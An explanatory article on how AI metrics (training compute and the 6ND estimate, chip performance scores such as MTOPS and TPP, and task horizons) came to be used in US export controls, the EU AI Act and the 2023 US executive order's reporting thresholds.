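# How training compute, chip performance and task horizons entered AI policy

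## What the metrics measure and the ways they enter policy

Training compute, chip performance and task horizons are measurements of artificial intelligence (AI) that governments have begun to use in law and policy. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Chip performance is, roughly, how fast a processor can perform such operations. A task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model is expected to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%.

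US export rules have used chip performance since 2022 to decide which processors need a licence. A 2023 US executive order and the European Union's 2024 AI Act set training compute thresholds above which developers take on extra duties. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced task horizons in 2025. Officials encounter them mostly through reports, as they do the trend data from the Stanford AI Index (an annual survey of the field) and Epoch AI (a research institute that keeps datasets on models and chips). Legislators mostly worry about the harm a model could do, but nobody can measure that directly, so they use measurable proxies.

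### Operations and operations per second

Computers store most of the numbers inside an AI model in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The speed of a chip or a cluster of chips is measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s is then the car's speed. A legal limit in FLOP/s applies to hardware regardless of how it is used, while a limit in FLOP applies to a model trained on any hardware.

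*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives an example that connects chip performance to training compute. Nvidia's A100 processor has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second in a common number format. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, one chip would take about 53,000 weeks to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At a third of their rated speed, 10,000 A100s would need about 16 weeks.

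The notation in older papers is easy to misread. Some use "FLOPs" for a number of operations and "FLOPS" for operations per second. OpenAI's early work used the petaflop/s-day, which is an amount of computation despite its speed-like name. It equals 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

### Where the formula 6ND comes from

For a language model, two numbers give a good estimate of training compute. N is the number of parameters, the numerical values inside the model that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training text. The estimate is

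C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the factor of six for the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. In the forward pass, the model processes a token by multiplying each parameter by an incoming value and adding the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how the model should change to predict better. It computes two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate values between layers, and each set takes about as many operations as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds 4N, for a total of 6N per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

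The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in view. In the standard Transformer that Kaplan and colleagues described, attention takes about n/12d times as much compute as the rest of the model, where n is the number of tokens in view and d is the width of the model's internal representation. The omission is therefore small for a wide model with a short window. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper presenting GPT-3, puts attention at typically less than 10% of the total compute for the models it covers.

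GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

OpenAI's own table has 3.14 × 10^23, because it starts from the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters. Four years later Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

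Meta published the same figure. It is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the US threshold of 10^26, so a model could be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU without being covered by the US reporting rule. The figure is also 120 times that for GPT-3, mostly because Meta used 52 times as many training tokens. The number of parameters grew only 2.3 times.

The formula is still in everyday use. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls it the standard approximation and applies it to more than a dozen open models. For one of them, Trinity Large, using the wrong parameter count would put the estimate on the wrong side of the EU line. Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters. N should be this active count, because the computation for a token doesn't use the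 parameters it skips. With 17 trillion training tokens, the estimate is then 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the EU line. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, well over it.

When a developer keeps N or D secret, analysts can estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their rated speed, the length of the run and an assumed rate of use. OpenAI tried both methods on AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012 that its creators trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. The hardware method gave 0.0058 petaflop/s-days and the operation count gave 0.0054. Agreement is often this good, though OpenAI warned that the hardware method can easily be off by a factor of two. An error of that size hardly matters for a model as far from both thresholds as GPT-3, but it could matter a great deal for an undisclosed model near one of them.

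There is also no agreed rule about which operations count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run on a huge body of text. They argue that the known regularities link performance to pre-training, and that later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the operations in the cases they knew. The EU's text also counts fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data.

### How compute became a sign of capability

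A count of operations measures how much computation went into training a model. Two pieces of research made the count usable as an indicator of what the model can do.

The first was a chart in "AI and Compute", which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published in May 2018 (now titled *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* on the company's site). They named better algorithms, more data and more compute as three drivers of AI progress. They wrote that the first two are hard to track, while compute is "unusually quantifiable". They plotted the amount of compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of one chip or the size of the largest data centre, because they thought it was the most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are.

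Between AlexNet in 2012 and the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero in 2017, training compute grew about 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. (AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* records that the first version of the post gave 3.5 months.) Moore's Law, the old rule of thumb for chip progress, would have given about a twelvefold increase over the same years at one doubling every 18 months.

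OpenAI's chart was a thin basis for a trend. It held only 15 systems, and OpenAI had picked well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time. OpenAI was open about this, and listed in an appendix important work that had needed very little compute. That list included "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, the design on which all the later language models depend. The work used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, while a translation system on the main chart used about 79.

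Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, repeated the exercise with 123 systems and found slower growth. Since 2010, compute had doubled about every six months, or about every ten for the largest models, which they treated as a separate group. They attributed the difference from the earlier estimate to small samples and the assumption of a single trend, and said they weren't confident in their division into two groups. Over five years, compute would grow by a factor of about 200,000 at the earlier estimate's doubling time of 3.4 months, but by a factor of about 1,500 at 5.7 months, their figure for ordinary models.

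The chart showed that developers were spending more compute. What they were getting for it was the subject of the second piece of research, the paper by Kaplan and colleagues from January 2020. They trained many language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and recorded the loss of each. Loss is a measure of bad prediction: for every token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the negative logarithm, and average. It fell along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law:

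L = (k / C)^0.050

Here C is compute, allocated in the best possible way, and k is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and the way of splitting text. The exponent is so small that ten times the compute reduces the loss by only about 11%. But the relation held over many orders of magnitude, and a developer could use it to predict the result of a training run before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the shape of the network made little difference. Varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. A regulator needs this second finding to justify using a single number to represent the whole model, because that would not work if design mattered as much as scale.

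Developers soon used the curve to plan their models. The GPT-3 paper credits Kaplan and McCandlish with predicting continued gains from a giant model and using scaling laws to guide its size, and Meta later did much the same for its largest Llama model. Compute therefore tracked capability among leading models partly because the companies were following the same recipe.

Advice on how to divide compute between model size and data has changed at least once. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute for larger models and little for more data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) favored more data. By one of its methods, a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on about 4.3 trillion tokens, 14 times as many as OpenAI used. Two models trained with equal compute can therefore differ in quality because one developer divided its compute badly between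 model size and data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, describes a scaling law as a local empirical model. The slope differs between experimental settings, and no theorem guarantees that the curve continues.

Loss is also an imperfect guide to capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that loss falls smoothly with compute, while performance on practical tasks can jump. OpenAI's early GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores rose well above chance. Some researchers answer that the jumps come from the scoring, because a test that gives no credit for a nearly correct sum hides gradual improvement. They may well be right about the mathematics, but a regulator still has to care about whether the model gets the answer. Compute is closely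 linked to loss, but loss is less closely linked to capability, and whether a capability leads to harm depends on who uses the model and for what. Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, still call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter.

### Binding and evidential use

A metric has a binding use when a legal text makes a duty or restriction depend on its value. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. According to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026, according to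 Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

Evidential use means citing a metric in a report, hearing or consultation to support a claim. In a 2022 report for policymakers, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology extended OpenAI's 3.4-month trend into the future and concluded that costs, chip supply and engineering difficulties made such growth unsustainable. The report did not change any company's legal duties. Within weeks Sevilla and colleagues had published their slower trend, and readers could discount the old one, whereas a wrong number in a statute stays in force until somebody amends it.

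Some uses are borderline. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that a court in a negligence case might treat a model's training compute as one indication that its developer could have foreseen the harm. This could affect the verdict, but it would still be evidential use because no particular value would decide the case.

Neither kind of use establishes the stronger claim that a metric caused a decision. The AI Act shows that European legislators adopted training compute as a criterion. It would take drafts, minutes and participants' testimony to establish whether the 2018 chart had persuaded anyone in Brussels, or whether legislators would have left the largest models alone if nobody had been counting operations. Amodei co-wrote both the 2018 post and the scaling-law paper, and Heim worked on the 2022 dataset before he defended thresholds in 2024. These connections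 suggest a plausible way for the idea to have reached policymakers, but they don't show that it changed a decision. The same caution applies when a metric is removed from the law. President Trump revoked the 2023 order together with many others on taking office, so the revocation is weak evidence that anyone in his administration had judged compute a bad measure.

According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, his own order of June 2026 instead provides for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, which will be used to determine what counts as a "covered frontier model", and a voluntary framework for developers.

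### Main events, 2017 to 2026

| Date | Event | Role of the metric |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | The AI Index, at Stanford University, publishes its first annual report | Evidential |
| May 2018 | OpenAI publishes "AI and Compute" | Research, partly addressed to policymakers |
| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues publish scaling laws for language models | Research |
| February 2022 | Sevilla and colleagues publish compute estimates for 123 systems | Research |
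| October 2022 | The US Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced chips to China | Binding (chip performance) |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with a reporting line at 10^26 operations | Binding (training compute) |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force, with a line at 10^25 FLOP | Binding (training compute) |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes Senate Bill 1047, which had a compute threshold | None: the bill never became law |
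| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | End of a binding use |
| March 2025 | METR publishes its first paper on task horizons | Research |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | Binding (training compute) |
| September 2025 | California enacts Senate Bill 53, with a line at 10^26 operations | Binding (training compute) |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Capability benchmark, with a voluntary framework |
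| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission gains the power to fine providers of general-purpose models | Enforcement of a binding use |

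## Chip performance limits in US export controls

The US Commerce Department first used chip performance to restrict AI in October 2022. But the US government had regulated computer exports by speed since at least 1992, and its first formula failed in ways that later recurred with AI chips.

### Speed limits for computers, 1992 to 2006

During the Cold War, the US and its allies coordinated their export restrictions through CoCom, a committee founded in 1949 to keep sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. Supercomputers were easy to control then because there were only a few, and American firms made nearly all of them. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, describes what happened as fast computers became common.

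The US government measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which officials calculated from the machine's design rather than by timing it on real work. In 1992 any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence. From 1996 the limit depended on which of four tiers the destination country was in. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Where it applied |
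|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports generally |
| 1996 | 7,000 (2,000 for military buyers) | Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 12,300 (6,500 for military buyers) | Tier 3 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, roughly doubling every year, though the first and last rows aren't strictly comparable. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), the rule behind the 28,000 limit, cited continuing technological advancement. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002) gave much the same reason for the 190,000 limit. McLoughlin and Fergusson give a more specific reason for that limit. Intel had released its Itanium processor, and American companies wanted to sell a popular server with 32 of them that scored 190,000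 MTOPS. By 2004 a new desktop computer scored between 6,000 and 12,000, at least 30 times the level that had needed a licence in 1992.

Buyers could also get around a limit on single machines by linking several weaker ones. In 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that Chinese users were doing this with American computers. The same problem led to the density limit for AI chips in 2023.

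Congress made the metric harder to replace by writing it into a statute. A 1997 defence act required exporters to give notice before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The president could raise that figure, but only after reporting to Congress and waiting six months, later cut to 60 days. A study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments had concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor benchmark. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the computer controls because there was no meaningful standard to base them on, but he kept them because the statute required it.

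The 40 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, agreed on a new formula to replace MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, brought it into US law with *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). BIS explained that the MTOPS calculation counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors now performed in bulk for video and sound. This overstated those processors' value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. BIS also admitted that, while raising the main limit several times, it had repeatedly overlooked an old cut-off of 500 MTOPS in another part of the regulations.

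The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies the speed, in trillions of operations per second, by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 for other processors. BIS chose these weights to reflect how the two types performed on a range of scientific applications. The limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, so a vector machine needed a licence once its speed reached about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and an ordinary machine needed one at 2.5 trillion.

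Officials had also considered formulas that included memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between a processor and its memory) or interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between processors). They rejected these formulas because of problems with definitions and because the calculations would require more confidential data from manufacturers. The later rules for AI chips used both measures. Adjusted Peak Performance still applies to whole computers, and its limit has also risen, reaching 70 weighted teraflops by late 2023.

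### How a White House team settled on chips

Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told the story of the chip controls in an interview recorded in late 2025, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. Between 2018 and 2020, as researchers worked out the scaling laws, he became convinced that computing power would decide the competition in AI. He said the 2020 paper on those laws was probably the strongest technical signal, and GPT-3 gave him more evidence a few months later. That summer he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that American policy should focus on computing power instead of data.

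In 2021 he arrived at the White House with a handful of people who shared this view, among them Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins. Most of the government was busy with COVID, Afghanistan and later Ukraine. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, gave the group what Buchanan calls "a lot of rope", but the group didn't get a rule through the other agencies until 2022. In a speech that September, Sullivan said the US should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. The rule came out the next month, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

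Buchanan's account is direct testimony that research on scaling influenced people who worked on a binding rule. This is stronger evidence than matching dates or overlapping names, though Buchanan took part in the work, is proud of the result and was speaking three years later. He also says the policy did not depend on believing in very powerful AI. The team justified it to others by citing the use of fast chips in nuclear weapons work and code-breaking. The scaling laws may therefore explain why this group pushed for the rule, but not why the rest of the government agreed to it.

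### The 2022 rule and the chips designed around it

Adjusted Peak Performance was unsuitable for this purpose because it excluded operations on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which AI developers mostly use to train models. Officials had removed such operations from the formula in 2006 because they made ordinary computers look too powerful. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) therefore introduced a new score for individual chips, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation.

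A chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the wording of the second condition, which adds up the traffic in both directions over all connections except those to ordinary working memory. BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of denial.

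The transfer rate matters because a large model is trained on thousands of chips that constantly share intermediate results. A fast chip with slow connections spends more time waiting for data. The limits also closely matched the specifications of Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training in most data centres. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links to other chips run at 600 GB/s.

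Since the controls covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid them by keeping a chip below one of the two thresholds. For China, it made the A800, a version of the A100 with the same score but links cut to 400 GB/s. It then made the H800, a version of the A100's successor, the H100, with links cut from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. The H800 had a score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit. Both chips were legal to sell in China without a licence.

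Engineers can do a lot to offset slow links between chips, for example by overlapping communication with calculation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security had already written in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that replaced the first limits, that some chips outside those limits provided "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

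### Total processing performance and performance density

The first formula had another weakness. It relied on a count of operations per second, but the rule didn't define an operation, and companies that wrote to BIS pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition either. BIS agreed. It considered publishing a guide to the calculation and decided to rewrite the formula instead, with help from its technical advisory committee. The new score is total processing performance (TPP):

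TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate computations (A × B + C) a chip can theoretically perform per second. Manufacturers, like the 6ND formula, count each of these computations as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the chip's data sheet. Many data sheets also list a figure twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but the TPP formula doesn't use that figure.

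The score multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes because chips work faster on shorter numbers. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying either figure by the corresponding bit length gives 4,992, so the score doesn't depend on which format the manufacturer advertises.

The second new measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the applicable area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 6.0. The 2023 rule used the two measures to define two tiers of controlled chips.

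- The upper tier covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.
- The lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing restricted chips with a larger number of small ones. If a manufacturer split the A100's design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, and a customer could connect three of them to roughly match the A100. But each chip would also have only a third of the area, about 275 square millimetres, so its density would still be 6.0 and it would fall in the upper tier. Splitting the design into four would put each chip below 1,600 and outside the rule, but a customer would need to connect four of them to replace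 one A100.

A manufacturer can also lower the density by getting less performance from the same silicon. The rules allow this, but it is expensive because the company has to pay for a large advanced chip and then sell it with reduced performance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) said in its press release that the new rule no longer used transfer rate to identify restricted chips. In a reply to comments printed with the rule, BIS said it had kept the transfer rate, but the press release is right, because the cut-offs for the two tiers do not include one. Without that condition, the TPP of the A800 and H800 was enough to require a licence.

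Asked what he would do differently, Buchanan said the team would have used the density parameter in 2022 and acted earlier on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip. Density would have made the first rule harder to evade with small chips. But the A800 and H800 were above the 4,800 limit from the start, and the rule didn't cover them because of its transfer condition. Without that condition, it would have covered them even without a density parameter.

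The rule also exempts chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres if their TPP is under 4,800. BIS wanted to keep the limits from covering more and more consumer chips as they got faster, as had happened with desktop computers under MTOPS.

### Why the H20 fell outside the limits

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. It has the same area of silicon as the H100, 814 square millimetres, but performs only 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, and its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. The first part of the lower tier starts at a TPP of 2,400 and the second at a density of 3.2. The H20 is below both thresholds, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.

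| Chip | TPP | Density | Links to other chips | Memory bandwidth | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 GB/s | about 2,000 GB/s | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 GB/s | about 2,000 GB/s | Not covered | Covered |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 GB/s | about 3,350 GB/s | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | about 4,000 GB/s | Not covered | Not covered |

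The H20 is a poor chip for training, with about 15% of the H100's TPP. Low TPP matters less for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read all the parameters in use from memory but performs only about two operations with each.

The H20 is faster than the H100 at running a 70-billion-parameter model for a single user, although the H100 has more than six times its TPP. If each parameter is stored in one byte, the chip must read 70 gigabytes from memory per token. This takes the H20 17.5 milliseconds at 4,000 GB/s, while the H100, which has slower memory, needs about 21 milliseconds. The H20 performs the 140 billion operations for each token in about half a millisecond, so a faster processor would hardly help.

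This example is the most favourable case for the H20. A chip that answers many users at once can read the parameters once for all of them, so arithmetic speed matters more. But the example shows that the 2023 limits, which BIS wrote to cover chips useful for training, did not account for memory in either TPP or density.

### The diffusion rule and the H20 reversals

In January 2025, in President Biden's last week in office, the Commerce Department extended the licence requirement to most of the world. Under this "diffusion rule", eighteen close allies could get the most advanced chips through a licence exception, according to Mintz's *Out with a Bang*. Licence applications for China, Russia and other countries of concern faced a presumption of denial. Other countries could each buy chips up to a standard quota equivalent to 50,000 advanced processors, and a company that met strict security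 standards could buy up to 320,000 over two years. Orders of up to 1,700 needed no licence and did not count against the quota.

The rule expressed these quantities in TPP, which had until then been applied only to individual chips. Each country's quota was 790 million TPP, equal to 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each, and a country that bought slower chips could have more of them. The rule also controlled models for the first time, requiring a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

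The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with the dozens of countries outside the top group.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. The published TPP and density limits did not change. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August the company agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging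 Chinese companies from buying the chip.

The April letter addressed the gap in the 2023 limits by naming the feature that made the H20 valuable. The July reversal had little to do with measurement, since the government had changed its view of the trade while the H20's specifications stayed the same.

### The January 2026 rule for the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the US would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee (Pillsbury 2026). The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Its TPP is about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20 and more than three times the level at which a chip needs a licence.

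The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It kept the licence requirement and changed how officials review applications. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, BIS now reviews exports from the US to China and Macau case by case. Other applications for China still face a presumption of denial, including those to ship the same chips from a third country.

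Like the 2022 limits, the new ones closely match existing products. The MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, is just under both limits. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is well above the TPP limit. Officials rejected memory bandwidth for the computer formula in 2006, but it now has a published limit, so a chip with a modest TPP and very fast memory would no longer qualify for the easier review.

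The rule attaches further conditions to the easier review:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the company has shipped to customers in the US.
- The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them.
- The buyer must screen its customers, and the application must list remote users based in China, Russia and several other countries or owned by companies from there.
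- An independent laboratory in the US must test a sample of the chips and confirm their TPP, memory bandwidth and other specifications before they leave the country.

Nvidia and AMD previously calculated these scores themselves from their chips' designs. The laboratory test gives the government an outside check on the scores, which it never had with MTOPS. The condition on American orders resembles the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chip companies serve domestic buyers first. The Senate included it in its annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final version in December.

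On 14 January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that he defined these chips by performance parameters similar, but not identical, to those in the export rule. The duty can apply to chips bound for China, because testing has to take place in the US. An H200 made in Taiwan must therefore enter the country before it can go on to China.

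### Nvidia's objections and the replies

Nvidia has argued mainly that the controls help its Chinese competitors. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that the restrictions had given Chinese companies the motivation and government support to develop their own chips. In January 2025, Nvidia had also called the diffusion rule misguided, saying it would restrict technology already found in ordinary gaming computers without making anyone safer.

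One commenter on BIS's 2022 rule had made a version of the first argument, writing that the controls had already given a significant boost to China's own materials suppliers. BIS replied that it knew Chinese firms might try to fill the gap. It said it had aimed the controls at key items that China needed and could not make itself, and that it would adjust them as that changed. BIS responded to the general complaint about lost business by saying that such concerns could not deter it from protecting national security.

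Buchanan answered that a lead in computing power only gives the US time. If the US doesn't use that time to bring AI into its own military and intelligence work, he said, it gets "zero points" for having had the lead. On this view, it doesn't matter much that China will eventually make good chips, as long as the controls delay them. Huang's figures don't settle the question, because Nvidia was bound to lose market share in a country where it could not sell its best products, and the figures don't show how fast Chinese chipmakers would have improved without the controls. Nvidia also stood to gain billions from a change of policy.

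By 2026 the government had come much closer to Nvidia's position. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the H200 decision by saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026). The idea is that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will keep building on them.

Other objections concern what a limit on chips can achieve. A commenter in 2022 pointed out that a Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre abroad without the chips entering China. BIS said it shared the concern, and in 2023 it asked cloud companies how it might regulate such rentals. Since January 2026, a rule has partly addressed this by requiring a list of remote users, but only for chips sold under that rule. Buchanan thinks the best argument against the controls is that the government may be unable to enforce them,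 though he never heard opponents make it at the time. He disagrees with the argument, and says the government could enforce the controls and should build up its capacity to do so.

The case for selling the H200 also depends on China wanting to buy it. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, cited a remark by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, that China was "rejecting" the chip. If the Chinese government keeps its companies from buying American chips even when the US allows the sale, looser limits will do little to keep Chinese developers dependent on them, and the controls can't be the only reason Nvidia has lost customers there.

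## The 10^26 threshold in the 2023 US executive order

The chip controls limited who could buy the hardware for training large models, but they gave the US government no regular information about what American companies were training. President Biden addressed this gap in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the order's threshold for training compute the first "living example" of such a threshold.

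### What companies had to report

The thresholds are in section 4.2 of the order. The full text is available as AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups. The first group was companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models", or showed an intent to. They had to tell the government, on an ongoing basis:

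- what they were training or planning to train, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and how they guarded them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and harmful behaviour, and what the company had done about the results.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and whether the model could copy itself.

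The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

Section 4.2 required a company above the threshold to report, but it did not forbid any training run or require permission for one.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by features that are easy to check: it is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and is useful in many contexts. But the model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. Nobody could tell in advance whether a model that a company had only planned would be easy to modify to give advice on weapons.

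The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions under which models and clusters would fall under the reporting duty, and to update them regularly. The Secretary had to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. The order set three numerical thresholds to apply "until such technical conditions are defined".

| What had to be reported | Interim threshold | For comparison |
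|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations | About five times the estimate for GPT-4 |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | About a third of GPT-3's training compute |
| A cluster in a single data centre, with networking above 100 gigabits per second | 10^20 operations per second | About 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips |

The order gives no reason for setting the biological threshold a thousand times lower, but presumably it did so because models of DNA or proteins need far less compute than leading language models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with very little compute by the standards of language models. It warns that some fields may need so little that a threshold doesn't restrict anything in practice. The biological threshold also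 fits badly with the order's own definition. A model trained only on protein sequences may not count as trained on "broad data", and it may well have fewer than the tens of billions of parameters the definition requires.

### How the cluster and model thresholds fit together

A cluster at the threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would reach the model threshold in a million seconds:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

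The same cluster would need about 35 days at a third of its rated speed, which is more realistic. The government could therefore learn from a report about a cluster that its owner would soon be able to train a reportable model.

The cluster threshold was easier to avoid than the model threshold. It covered only machines in a single data centre, so a company could have split its chips between two sites and kept each below 10^20 operations per second. But if it used both sites to train one model, the operations at both would have counted towards the model threshold, and it would have had to report the model if the total passed 10^26. A company with a smaller cluster could also reach that total by training for longer.

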